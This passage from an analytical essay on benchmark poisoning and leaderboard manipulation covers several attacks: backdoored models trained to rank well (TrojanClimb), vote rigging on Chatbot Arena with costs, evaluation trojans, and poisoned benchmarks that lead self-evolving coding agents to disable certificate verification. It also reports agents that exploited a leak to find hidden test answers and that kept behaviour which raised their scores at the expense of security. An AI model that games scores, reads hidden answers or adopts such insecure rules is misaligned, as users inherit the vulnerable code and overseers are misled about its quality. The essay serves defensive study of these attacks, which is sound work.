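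One argument for benchmark secrecy uses economic models in which one party sets a test and another decides how to prepare for it. In most of these models, the party preparing gains less from gaming the test when it can't tell exactly what the test will reward.

Test questions are harder to keep secret with AI models than with students. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send every question to the company, which may log them. SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI, therefore blocks models that may already have seen its prompts. Truong and colleagues also point out a conflict of interest, since Scale AI sells training data to the kind of company whose models it ranks.

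A compromise is to show developers part of the test and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the visible part, it may have trained on that part. FrontierMath works roughly like this. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to all 290 problems in the three easier tiers but only 237 of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. With so few problems in the second group, the difference would have had to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. On the hardest tier, the model did better on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

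A split test can catch blatant training on the visible part, but it is likely to miss small effects. It also can't reveal a hostile author, who could poison both parts equally and leave no gap between them.

Authors can also keep writing new tasks. Yang and colleagues call for fresh, one-time exams, perhaps taken from weekly programming contests. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. New tasks can't be in the training data of a model that already exists, though the model may have seen something very similar. The main drawback is the work involved. Authors who use templates to save effort may only change the names and numbers, which brings back the GSM-8K problem. New tasks have also had the least scrutiny, so replacing them often gives a dishonest contributor more chances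 to add a poisoned one.

### Backdoors that benchmark authors plant themselves

Cheng and colleagues plant marked questions in test data to detect models that have trained on it. Before releasing a benchmark, its authors mix in some questions that contain a trigger phrase and whose listed answer is an arbitrary option, regardless of which option is right. A model that trains on the file learns to choose that option when the phrase appears. The authors can later test any model for this behaviour just by asking it questions.

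In a first demonstration, they replaced a tenth of a set of MMLU-Pro questions with questions of this kind. Llama 2 chose the planted option on 9.2% of the replacements before training and 97.5% after one pass.

With only one trigger, an innocent model might prefer the planted option by chance. This happened to two of the five clean models that they tested on MMLU-Pro. They therefore use several triggers and draw each one's target answer at random. A trigger counts as activated if the model's most common answer to the questions containing it matches the target. Suppose there are B triggers and K possible answers. A model that has never seen the file can't know the random targets, so each trigger has a 1/K chance of matching, and the probability of at least t matches is:

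P(at least t matches) = sum over i from t to B of C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i)

C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of B. For eight triggers and ten options, the chance of seven or more matches is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about one in 1.4 million. The calculation holds even if a model strongly prefers one option, because the randomness comes from the targets, not the model.

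On MMLU-Pro with eight triggers, every model trained on the file activated at least seven, and no clean model activated more than one. The method also worked on open-ended questions, where the planted behaviour was to start the answer with a particular phrase, although Llama 2 activated only four of the six triggers.

Cheng and colleagues used small models and tested them immediately after training them on the test data. An appendix covers training on a mixture of the test data and a much larger dataset. They don't claim to catch every developer who cheats, since a developer might remove the backdoor, and the method can't protect benchmarks that are already public.

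The results show that an attacker could use a test set to plant a backdoor in a model. The planted habit was harmless, but the method doesn't require it to be. The researchers tested the models on the same questions used to train them, so a model could have memorised each answer separately. Memorisation probably explains only a small part of the result, though. After one training pass, Llama 2 got fewer than half of the ordinary questions right in a similar run, so it can't have memorised most of the answers, yet it followed the trigger almost every time.

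If many authors used dye packs, benchmarks would be harder to inspect, because a reviewer who found an odd phrase and a wrong answer would also have to consider whether an honest author had put them there as a trap.

### How long faulty tasks survive

None of these methods shows whether anyone would notice a bad task in the benchmark itself. Several recent audits give some idea of how carefully people check.

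Expert review missed many flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified, which should have been one of the best-checked benchmarks. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of these, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one and, as mentioned earlier, the audit found 59.4% of them flawed. Most of the flawed problems had tests that required details missing from the problem description, such as the name of a new function.

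The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed. It corresponds to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Those 82 are far more than the 14 poisoned tasks that could reverse the choice between models in the earlier bug-fixing example, though accidental flaws would rarely all favour the same model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person reports auditing the full set, finding 15–24%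 of the tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply from the maintainers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

A model can still earn points on broken tasks. The best result on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, so the model failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents and researcher rejected. Some of these probably had tests that accept incomplete repairs, which the human reviewers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

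Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and other experts vetted them. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, and *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2%. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro for *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI found by chance two faulty problems that the model should have received credit for. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

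Faulty tasks can survive expert review and remain in a prominent benchmark for a long time. The audits don't measure how often planted tasks would survive, and they could survive more or less often than honest mistakes. An attacker can test tasks on reviewers and models in advance and release only the ones that nobody questions. But planted tasks must have something in common to push models in one direction, and a reviewer might notice the pattern.

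The SWE-bench Verified audit began with tasks that a strong model kept failing, so a planted task that models pass easily, for example by writing insecure code, would never have reached the reviewers. The SWE-bench Pro audit did look for tests that were too lenient, but neither audit searched for hostile tasks. To measure how well reviewers catch them, someone would have to plant harmless examples and count how many the reviewers find. AI-assisted review should at least reduce the work such checks take, and OpenAI thinks flaws are already much easier to detect than they were a short time ago.

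The defences against contamination all assume that the benchmark's author is honest, so they don't check for hostile tasks. Publishing the design of a hidden benchmark wouldn't reveal a hostile task, and DyePack even relies on the author to put wrong answers in the test file. These methods are meant to prevent or detect training on the test data, and they do very little to protect developers from a hostile benchmark.

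## Leaderboards, hosts and copies as points of tampering

A benchmark can lead developers to a bad model even if its author is honest. An attacker may train a harmful model to do well on it, cast false votes in a public ranking, or alter the copy of the benchmark that developers download.

### Using a leaderboard to spread a poisoned model

An attacker who has planted a backdoor in a model still has to get people to use it. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes TrojanClimb, a method that trains a model both to misbehave in a particular way and to rank well on a leaderboard, so that users will find and download it.

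The attacker in their threat model controls the model completely and knows how the leaderboard ranks its entries, which most operators publish. Starting from a good open model saves the attacker a lot of computing. Training then minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

total = a × poison + b × utility + c × benchmark + d × recognition

The poison loss falls as the model learns the unwanted behaviour. The utility loss rises if the model gets worse at ordinary work or, in a version that takes less compute, if its weights move far from the original model's. The benchmark loss measures how far the model's result on the leaderboard's test data is from the result that would earn a chosen rank. An attacker might aim for second place because a suspiciously good result could lead the operator to investigate. On leaderboards where people vote on anonymous answers, the recognition loss makes the model's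 answers distinctive so that the attacker can pick them out. The attacker drops any of these terms that a particular leaderboard makes unnecessary.

Suri and colleagues tried this on four kinds of model. The ranks in the table are for leaderboards with fixed tests.

| Kind of model | Planted behaviour | Attack success rate, before and after | Rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (for document search) | Prefers negative documents about one company | 18.2% → 97.7% | 57 → 26 |
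| | Prefers documents that contain one web address | 18.5% → 93.5% | 57 → 34 |
| Text generation | Adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 0% → 89.9% | 59 → 27 |
| | Gives children's poems American themes that nobody asked for | 0% → 83.0% | 59 → 39 |
| Text-to-speech | Sounds sleepy when a text names one company | 16.9% → 98.7% | 15 → 20 |
| Text-to-image | Adds a brand's logo to people's clothes | 0.9% → 96.9% | 6 → 4 |

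The embedding and text models rose in rank because Suri and colleagues also trained them on the leaderboard's own test data. They trained the text model on 198 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 100 poisoned examples. They couldn't do the same for the speech model because its leaderboard doesn't disclose its reference recordings, and the poisoned model fell five places. No public leaderboard with a fixed test existed for image models, so they built one. The poisoned image model rose on measures of how well pictures match their prompts but dropped modestly on picture quality.

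In the speech test, the researchers counted a success whenever a sentence took longer to say with the trigger company's name than with any of four other companies' names. A model that treated all five names alike would succeed about one time in five, close to the 16.9% they measured before the attack. The success rate afterwards was 98.7%, so the trigger reliably slows the speech, but this measure doesn't show by how much.

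These experiments are good evidence that a model can carry a backdoor without losing its rank, but much weaker evidence that the model would then spread. Suri and colleagues calculated where their models would rank but didn't submit them. A model in 26th place may not attract many users, and their survey lists the text leaderboard, OpenCompass, as not accepting submissions.

Download figures show that people download models from strangers. In May 2025, modified versions of existing models made up 38% of text-generation downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public host of models and datasets. One person's compressed copy of Microsoft's Phi 3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads that month, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's original. An attacker might therefore do better by offering a convenient copy of a popular model than by trying to climb a leaderboard.

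### Fixed tests and public votes

Suri and colleagues surveyed 24 leaderboards. Fifteen used fixed tests and nine used votes. By their count, eight of the 15 both published their test data and let people submit models. MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models, accepted scores that submitters had calculated themselves. On leaderboards like these, an attacker can work in private and know the model's rank before submitting it. If the operator keeps the test data secret, the attacker has to start with a model that already ranks well and avoid damaging it.

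Because a leaderboard based on votes has no answer key to train on, an attacker has to recognise the target model among anonymous answers and then cast false votes. Recognising the model is easy for someone who trained it to have a recognisable habit. In local simulations, Suri and colleagues never mistook another model for their own and missed their own at most 0.2% of the time. They didn't simulate the voting that would follow and relied on other researchers' work for that.

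### How many false votes it takes

The best-known voting leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then simply Arena. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals which models they were. It gives each model a score Q by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes:

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/s))

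Here s is a constant that sets the scale. If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can usually identify a model from its answers. Asking the model for its name works more than 90% of the time, but the leaderboard site discards votes from conversations that mention model names. So the researchers gave 22 models the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words in their answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier identified most target models with more than 95% accuracy.

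They then simulated an attacker on 1.7 million real votes. This attacker votes only when the target seems to be one of the two models, and otherwise starts another round.

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more rounds than votes because the simulation picks models almost uniformly, so the target appears in only about one round in 65. On the real site, some models may require fewer rounds. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) says that the site shows a model more often if its score is high or still uncertain, which would help anyone promoting a strong new model.

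Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to also use rounds in which the target model doesn't appear. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the score of a third. Suppose the target is just behind a rival that owes its position largely to wins over model X. Voting against X whenever it appears lowers X's score and makes the rival's wins count for less. The attacker needs to recognise every model to do this, not just the target.

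In simulations on a similar set of past votes, Min and colleagues raised a model's rank with only hundreds of false votes. They count every round as a vote, so their figure should be compared with the tens of thousands of rounds in the table. In one demonstration, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places with rigging, compared with one place over about 27,000 ordinary votes. One version of their attack uses the full voting history, while another needs only the scores on the public leaderboard.

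An attacker can also enter extra models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry rankings implicitly reduce to the Borda count, a voting rule with well-known weaknesses. The Borda count scores each model by its average win rate against all the others, so the scores depend on which models are entered. Suppose model B beats model A 55% of the time, while a weak model C loses to A 85% of the time and to B 77% of the time. B's average win rate is 66% and A's is 65%. If somebody adds an exact copy of C, A's average rises to 71.7% and B's to 69.7%. A now leads, although no model has changed and nobody has voted dishonestly. An operator can refuse obvious duplicates, but a lightly modified copy might pass as a new model.

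Close rankings can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the model that took first place after the removal had lost to a much weaker one. The percentage implies a dataset of under 100,000 votes, much smaller than the one Huang and colleagues used. The two leading models were successive previews of OpenAI's GPT-4, so a developer who picked the wrong one would probably have lost little. The Decoder reports that every platform in the study was similarly fragile except MT-bench, where changing the leader required removing 2.74% of the ratings.

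### What the operators have done

Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for suspicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests when the paper came out in January 2025. In a note included in the paper, the operators said they were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker who imitated ordinary voters well might leave no obvious sign.

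Huang and colleagues tested this kind of imitation against a detector that compares a user's votes with those of typical users. It could catch an attacker who voted randomly whenever the target model was absent, but an attacker who voted according to the public ranking in those rounds easily avoided detection. The operator can add random noise to the published scores so that an attacker who copies them stands out, but noise strong enough to work well also makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

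Raising the attacker's costs may be more practical. Without defences, the main expense is training the classifier, which Huang and colleagues put at $440. If the site rejected prompts that somebody had already used, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20. Moving a model from second to first would then cost about $99,000 if every round needed a new prompt, but about $1,500 if the rule applied only to rounds that ended in a vote.

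Some people could profit from even a brief change in rank. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* reported around $20 million in trading on AI prediction markets in August 2025 and described a trader who watches LMArena for clues. He made $10,000 within hours by buying contracts and selling them before the final result. Such profits give people a motive to rig votes, but they don't show that anyone has done so for money.

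Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that since June 2026, one of its leaderboards has ranked agents partly by users' behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting files or try again. A fake user could imitate this behaviour too, though it would take longer than clicking on an answer. In May, Arena corrected for voters' tendency to prefer the answer on the left, among other biases. The correction makes honest votes more accurate but isn't meant to stop dishonest ones.

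Even honest votes can mislead if people voted on a different model from the one they can download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters, and should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the public version of the model.

LMArena's later policy allows companies to test several unreleased versions, and marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that fresh votes quickly remove the advantage of choosing the best of several test results. Fresh votes should remove any advantage that came from luck, but not the advantage of a version that voters prefer to the one on sale.

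### Making an open model look weaker

Some attackers might want a good model to rank badly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, considers an attacker who can alter an open-weight model before others test it, such as the original developer or someone who distributes a copy. The attack lowers the model's benchmark scores, and ordinary fine-tuning largely reverses the drop.

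One method fine-tunes the model on instructions paired with the wrong responses, which makes it worse at following instructions. Another uses unlearning, a kind of training that reduces a model's ability to produce particular material. The paper also describes attacks that lower scores on many benchmarks at once, for example by unlearning a single substitute dataset.

This attack could easily mislead our bug-fixing company. Suppose it compares two open models before choosing one to fine-tune. Model A would normally score 70 but scores 50 after the attack, while model B scores 60. The company picks B, although A would have been better after fine-tuning. The benchmark's tasks and answers are all correct, and the score accurately measures the altered copy.

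In tests on 15 models and six benchmarks, brief fine-tuning restored 64% to 142% of the original performance. Much of the damage remains at the low end of this range, while at the high end fine-tuning must have added new abilities as well as repairing the model. A more useful comparison for a developer would be with an undamaged copy that had the same fine-tuning.

Despite its name, the attack doesn't seem to require a model that can tell when somebody is testing it. The methods above damage the model more generally, so a user might notice the problem in ordinary conversation. A company that suspects an attack can compare the file with the original developer's release, if that developer is trustworthy. It can also give all the candidates the same short fine-tuning before ranking them, which costs more but is closer to how the company will use the model.

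### Altered copies of a benchmark

Developers can also end up with a bad copy of the benchmark. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can happen with training data. It studied large image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, so the pictures can change after someone has checked the list. The researchers found that an attacker could control 0.01% of either of two large datasets by buying expired web domains for about $60. They also described how an attacker could make a harmful edit to Wikipedia just before one of its regular snapshots, so that the snapshot is taken before volunteers can undo the edit.

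Most benchmarks are small enough to distribute as complete files, so expired domains are less of a problem. But tests for agents often download software packages or visit websites while they run, and an attacker who controls one of these packages or sites can change the test without editing the benchmark's files.

In Roesner and Kohno's threat model, an attacker may publish a new benchmark or quietly distribute a modified copy of a known one. In one of their experiments, the clean and poisoned benchmarks differ only in whether the test servers present trusted security certificates. A developer who compared the wording of the tasks would find no difference, so a useful comparison has to include the whole test environment.

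Hugging Face stores datasets in Git, which records every change and gives each version an identifier, so a developer can request an exact version. The usual download command fetches the latest version, so two teams that run it a month apart may use different tasks without knowing it. Requesting an exact version prevents later changes from affecting the results, but it doesn't help if that version already differed from the original. To detect that, the developer needs something from the original author to compare it with, such as a checksum or a signed release.

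Other users may spot a bad copy first, but their warnings are easy to miss. Suri and colleagues note that the owner of a model's page on Hugging Face can close a problem report, and visitors then see it only if they look through closed reports. They suggest showing prominent security warnings before people download. An attacker who hosts an altered benchmark could presumably hide complaints in the same way.

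### When the system under test interferes

The system under test could also tamper with a benchmark. An agent with internet access during a test might try to break into the host that stores the tasks, perhaps to find out how the scoring works. If it gained write access, it could alter the benchmark for every developer who downloads it from that host. Developers should therefore consider what the system can reach, as well as who wrote the tasks.

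An agent may be able to get a benchmark's answers without breaking into anything. Roesner and Kohno designed their tests to keep the reference solutions and hidden tests away from the agent until scoring, but one model found them through the version-history leak mentioned earlier. Such a leak inflates scores in an ordinary evaluation. If a system keeps the highest-scoring versions of an agent, the leak could also favour versions that search for the answers, even though nobody set out to poison the benchmark.

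## Poisoned benchmarks and coding agents that modify themselves

An agent that keeps whatever raises its score can pass bad behavior on to later versions of itself. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described an attack that exploits a similar problem in compilers, which translate the source code people write into the machine code computers run. Roesner and Kohno asked whether an attacker could carry out a modern equivalent by supplying only a benchmark.

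### Thompson's compiler

Developers usually build a new version of a compiler with the old one. In Thompson's attack, an attacker makes two changes to a compiler. The first makes the compiler add a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, such as the one that handles logins. The second makes it reinsert both changes whenever it compiles a new compiler. The attacker can then remove both changes from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but if they compile it with the poisoned compiler, they get another poisoned compiler. Thompson concluded that people can trust only code they wrote entirely themselves.

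Self-modifying coding agents resemble compilers because each version helps to build the next. Even if the starting agent and the model inside it are both clean, as Thompson's source code was, later versions can still write insecure code. In Roesner and Kohno's tests, the agents kept writing insecure code even as they continued to evolve on clean tasks.

However, Thompson's attacker has to alter the compiler, while an attacker with a poisoned benchmark never touches the agent. Thompson's attack also works every time, because a compiler follows fixed rules. The benchmark attack is less reliable, since it depends on what a language model proposes, which the attacker doesn't control. Finally, Thompson's backdoor is much better hidden because it exists only in machine code, whereas a poisoned agent's harmful behavior comes from readable instructions or code that a developer can find and delete.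 Once deleted, the behavior won't come back unless the agent uses the poisoned benchmark again.

### How the three agents change themselves

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) defines a coding agent as self-evolving only if it keeps its changes and does better in later coding when it uses them. A poisoned agent can appear to meet this definition if its improvement is measured only on the poisoned benchmark. Roesner and Kohno attacked three published systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents.

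Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, adapted an older idea, the Gödel machine. This is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores instead. Each round of their system works as follows:

1. The system picks an existing version of the agent as a parent, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring.
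2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature. This step is called diagnosis.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts ten benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
5. The system adds the new version to an archive with its score, unless the version has lost the ability to edit code.

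After 80 rounds, the agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks had risen from 20% to 50%. It had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and it had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. These changes also helped on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, where the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. An attacker needs a harmful change to carry over to other tasks in the same way.

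The second system, SICA, comes from Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. The best version so far always makes the next change. Robeyns and colleagues define "best" with a utility score:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

An attempt that runs out of time gets half of this score. Suppose a secure and an insecure attempt at a task each cost $2 and take 120 seconds, but only the insecure one passes the tests. The secure attempt gets 0.35 and the insecure one gets 0.85. The formula doesn't measure security, so the system would keep building from the insecure version. With unpoisoned benchmarks, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds. The rounds cost about $7,000 in total.

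Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the Darwin Gödel Machine to work other than coding, such as grading mathematics. Their agent has two parts. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent edits the task agent and can also edit itself. The meta agent's starting instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. In the main experiments, the rules for scoring versions and choosing parents are outside its reach. The chance that a version becomes a parent is proportional to this weight:

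weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the version's score, m is the average score of the three best versions, and n is the number of working offspring that version already has. Suppose the archive holds three versions, none with offspring. Two of them switch off a security check and score 1, and the third leaves it on and scores 0.4. Then m is 0.8, and the weights are 0.88 for each insecure version and 0.018 for the secure one. The system is about 49 times as likely to choose a particular insecure version as the secure one. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar rule.

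All three systems can edit any part of their agent's code. In response to the attack, the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote new tools, while SICA and Hyperagents rewrote the instructions for the part of the agent that does the coding.

### An attacker who controls only the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, had already warned that changes made purely for benchmark performance might introduce vulnerabilities, and that the self-modification loop could make them worse over successive generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, but nobody was trying to cause any. Other researchers had suggested that an attacker might deliberately poison the tasks, and Roesner and Kohno believe they are the first to test this systematically from start to finish.

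Their attacker controls only the benchmark, including its scoring. The attack succeeds if later versions of the agent write a particular vulnerability into their code at a non-trivial rate on neutral tasks.

A reviewer could easily spot the simplest kind of poisoned benchmark, one that gives points for insecure code, so Roesner and Kohno looked for tasks in which the insecure code is a reasonable solution. They tried five kinds of vulnerability in early tests, and the most promising involved the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

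When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, the site presents a certificate and the program checks that a trusted authority has signed it. Without this check, someone who can intercept the connection can pose as the site and read or alter the data exchanged. Developers sometimes have a good reason to switch the check off. For example, a company's internal test server may use a certificate it signed itself, which the check would reject.

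The poisoned benchmark has five tasks, and each asks for a short Python function that fetches something over HTTPS. All the test servers use self-signed certificates so that the agent can pass only by turning off certificate verification. The clean benchmark has the same tasks, but its servers use trusted certificates. An AI coding assistant wrote all the benchmark code under a researcher's direction, so a real attacker might not need much programming skill.

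### From a failed test to a general rule

Roesner and Kohno first measured how often the vulnerability got through each step of the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop. They had changed its diagnosis prompt to encourage tools that write code, for reasons explained below. They used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B.

| Step | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent switches the check off in poisoned tasks | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
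| Starting agent switches the check off in clean tasks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Diagnosis proposes a tool that writes the insecure code | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Agent builds the tool with the vulnerability in it | 19 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

The starting agent fails most of the poisoned tasks because it usually leaves the check on. Its logs therefore contain repeated certificate errors and some successful attempts that switched the check off. In about a quarter of cases, the model that read these logs proposed a tool that would write the insecure code automatically.

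Multiplying the last two rows gives the chance that a round produces an insecure tool, which is about 22% with gpt-oss-120b and 23% with Qwen. If every round had the same chance, a run of 12 rounds would produce at least one such tool about 95% of the time with either model. The true figure may differ because the logs change as the agent evolves.

Both models did produce insecure tools in full runs of 12 rounds. With Qwen, both runs produced a tool that always left the check out of the code it wrote. When the agent later had to fetch a page from an ordinary public website, it called the tool and copied the result into its solution. With gpt-oss-120b, one of the two runs produced a tool that omitted the check by default, but on neutral tasks the agent never used it and instead wrote its own code, which was safe.

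SICA needed fewer steps because its agent edited its own instructions and didn't have to build a tool and then call it. In the two runs with Qwen, an instruction to switch off the check appeared in the first and second rounds. The language models that review each proposed change in SICA let these instructions through. In Hyperagents, similar instructions appeared by the third round of one run and the second round of the other.

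Switching off the check was a sensible way to pass the five tasks, but the agents wrongly turned this into a general rule for HTTPS. Some of the instructions included a condition, which the agents ignored. In the SICA run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, the instruction was to provide a way to switch off the check when needed. The agent switched it off in every neutral task, including those where the website had a valid certificate. In one of the Qwen runs, the agent did the same on an ordinary website and gave self-signed certificates as the reason.

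The poisoned benchmark contained only these five tasks. If an attacker hid them among hundreds of ordinary ones, most of the failures in the logs would come from the ordinary tasks, and the diagnosis might never mention certificates. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether such a diluted attack would work. The question matters because an attacker who alters a well-known benchmark would probably want to keep most of its tasks.

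### Results on neutral tasks

After each run, Roesner and Kohno gave the evolved agent ten new tasks, three times each. These tasks also involved fetching something from the web, but from public sites with valid certificates, and nothing in them suggested switching off the certificate check. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions switched it off anyway. An entry such as "30/30, 30/30" gives the results of two separate runs.

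| System | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified prompt) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30, 0/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30, 0/30 | not reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 (one run) | not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |

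The clean runs are good evidence that the poisoned benchmark caused the vulnerability. None of the 240 solutions from the eight clean runs switched off the check, even though one of the clean Qwen runs had produced a tool that could leave it out on request. SICA with Sonnet 4.5 had no clean run, but the same model wrote only safe code after the clean Hyperagents runs, so it probably wouldn't have switched off the check without the attack.

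For each agent, the researchers tested the highest-scoring version that still had the relevant tool or instruction, which wasn't always the final version. This could have made the attack look more successful than it was, but in all seven successful runs, a user of the system would have received the same version.

The results are much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work. There were only one or two runs per condition, and the 30 solutions in a run all come from one evolved agent, so they are not separate tests of the attack. Two successes out of two would happen a quarter of the time even if the attack worked in only half of all runs. The five poisoned runs of SICA and Hyperagents all succeeded, which would happen only about 3% of the time at that rate. But Roesner and Kohno had chosen this vulnerability because it did well in early tests. Most attackers would presumably have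 to do a similar search, and many of their first ideas would fail.

### When the web access is incidental

The ten neutral tasks were fairly similar to the five in the benchmark. An agent that switched off the check only in short functions for fetching web pages would be less of a threat than one that did so in all kinds of programs. So the researchers wrote five more tasks in which the program has to use the web but mainly does something else, such as install a software package or look up a city's coordinates. They tried each task in two versions, one that mentioned HTTPS in the description and one that showed it only in the web address.

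| System and model | Run | HTTPS in the description | HTTPS only in the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified prompt), Qwen3.5-397B | 1 | 15/15 | 12/15 |
| | 2 | 14/15 | 14/15 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 1 | 14/15 | 10/15 |
| | 2 | 13/15 | 11/15 |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| | 2 | 15/15 | 15/15 |

For comparison, the researchers tested each system's starting agent, and none of these switched off the check in these tasks. With Qwen, the evolved agents switched it off in 93% of solutions when the description mentioned HTTPS and 78% when it didn't. With Sonnet 4.5, they switched it off in every solution. This may be because Sonnet follows instructions more consistently, including bad ones, though the agents' instructions also differed from run to run.

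These solutions did what the tasks asked, so a developer who only ran the program would see nothing wrong. The package installer is particularly worrying because someone who can intercept its connection could replace the package with a malicious one, unless the installer's other checks prevent it.

### The change to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Roesner and Kohno's attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine worked only after they changed the diagnosis prompt, as described earlier. In the original prompt, Zhang and colleagues ask for improvements to the agent's general coding abilities and discourage fixes for particular tasks. They told reviewers of their paper that they did this to prevent over-specialisation. In early experiments with the original prompt, Roesner and Kohno never saw the system propose a tool that writes insecure code.

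They then removed the parts of the prompt that discouraged specialised tools. They also added encouragement to build helpers for recurring kinds of problem and tools that write ready-made code into a solution. The new prompt contained no mention of certificates and no request for insecure code, but it encouraged the kind of tool that the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno describe the change to the prompt as substantial.

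The 30/30 results for this system show that a tool can carry the vulnerability from a benchmark into later work, but not that an attacker could poison the system as its developers released it. The evidence that the original prompt prevents the attack is also limited, because it comes from preliminary experiments, and a different benchmark might get past that prompt. The stronger evidence for a practical attack comes from SICA and Hyperagents, whose prompts the researchers left unchanged. Both have open-ended instructions for self-improvement, with no warning against changes that help only on the benchmark.

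### Models and scaffolds

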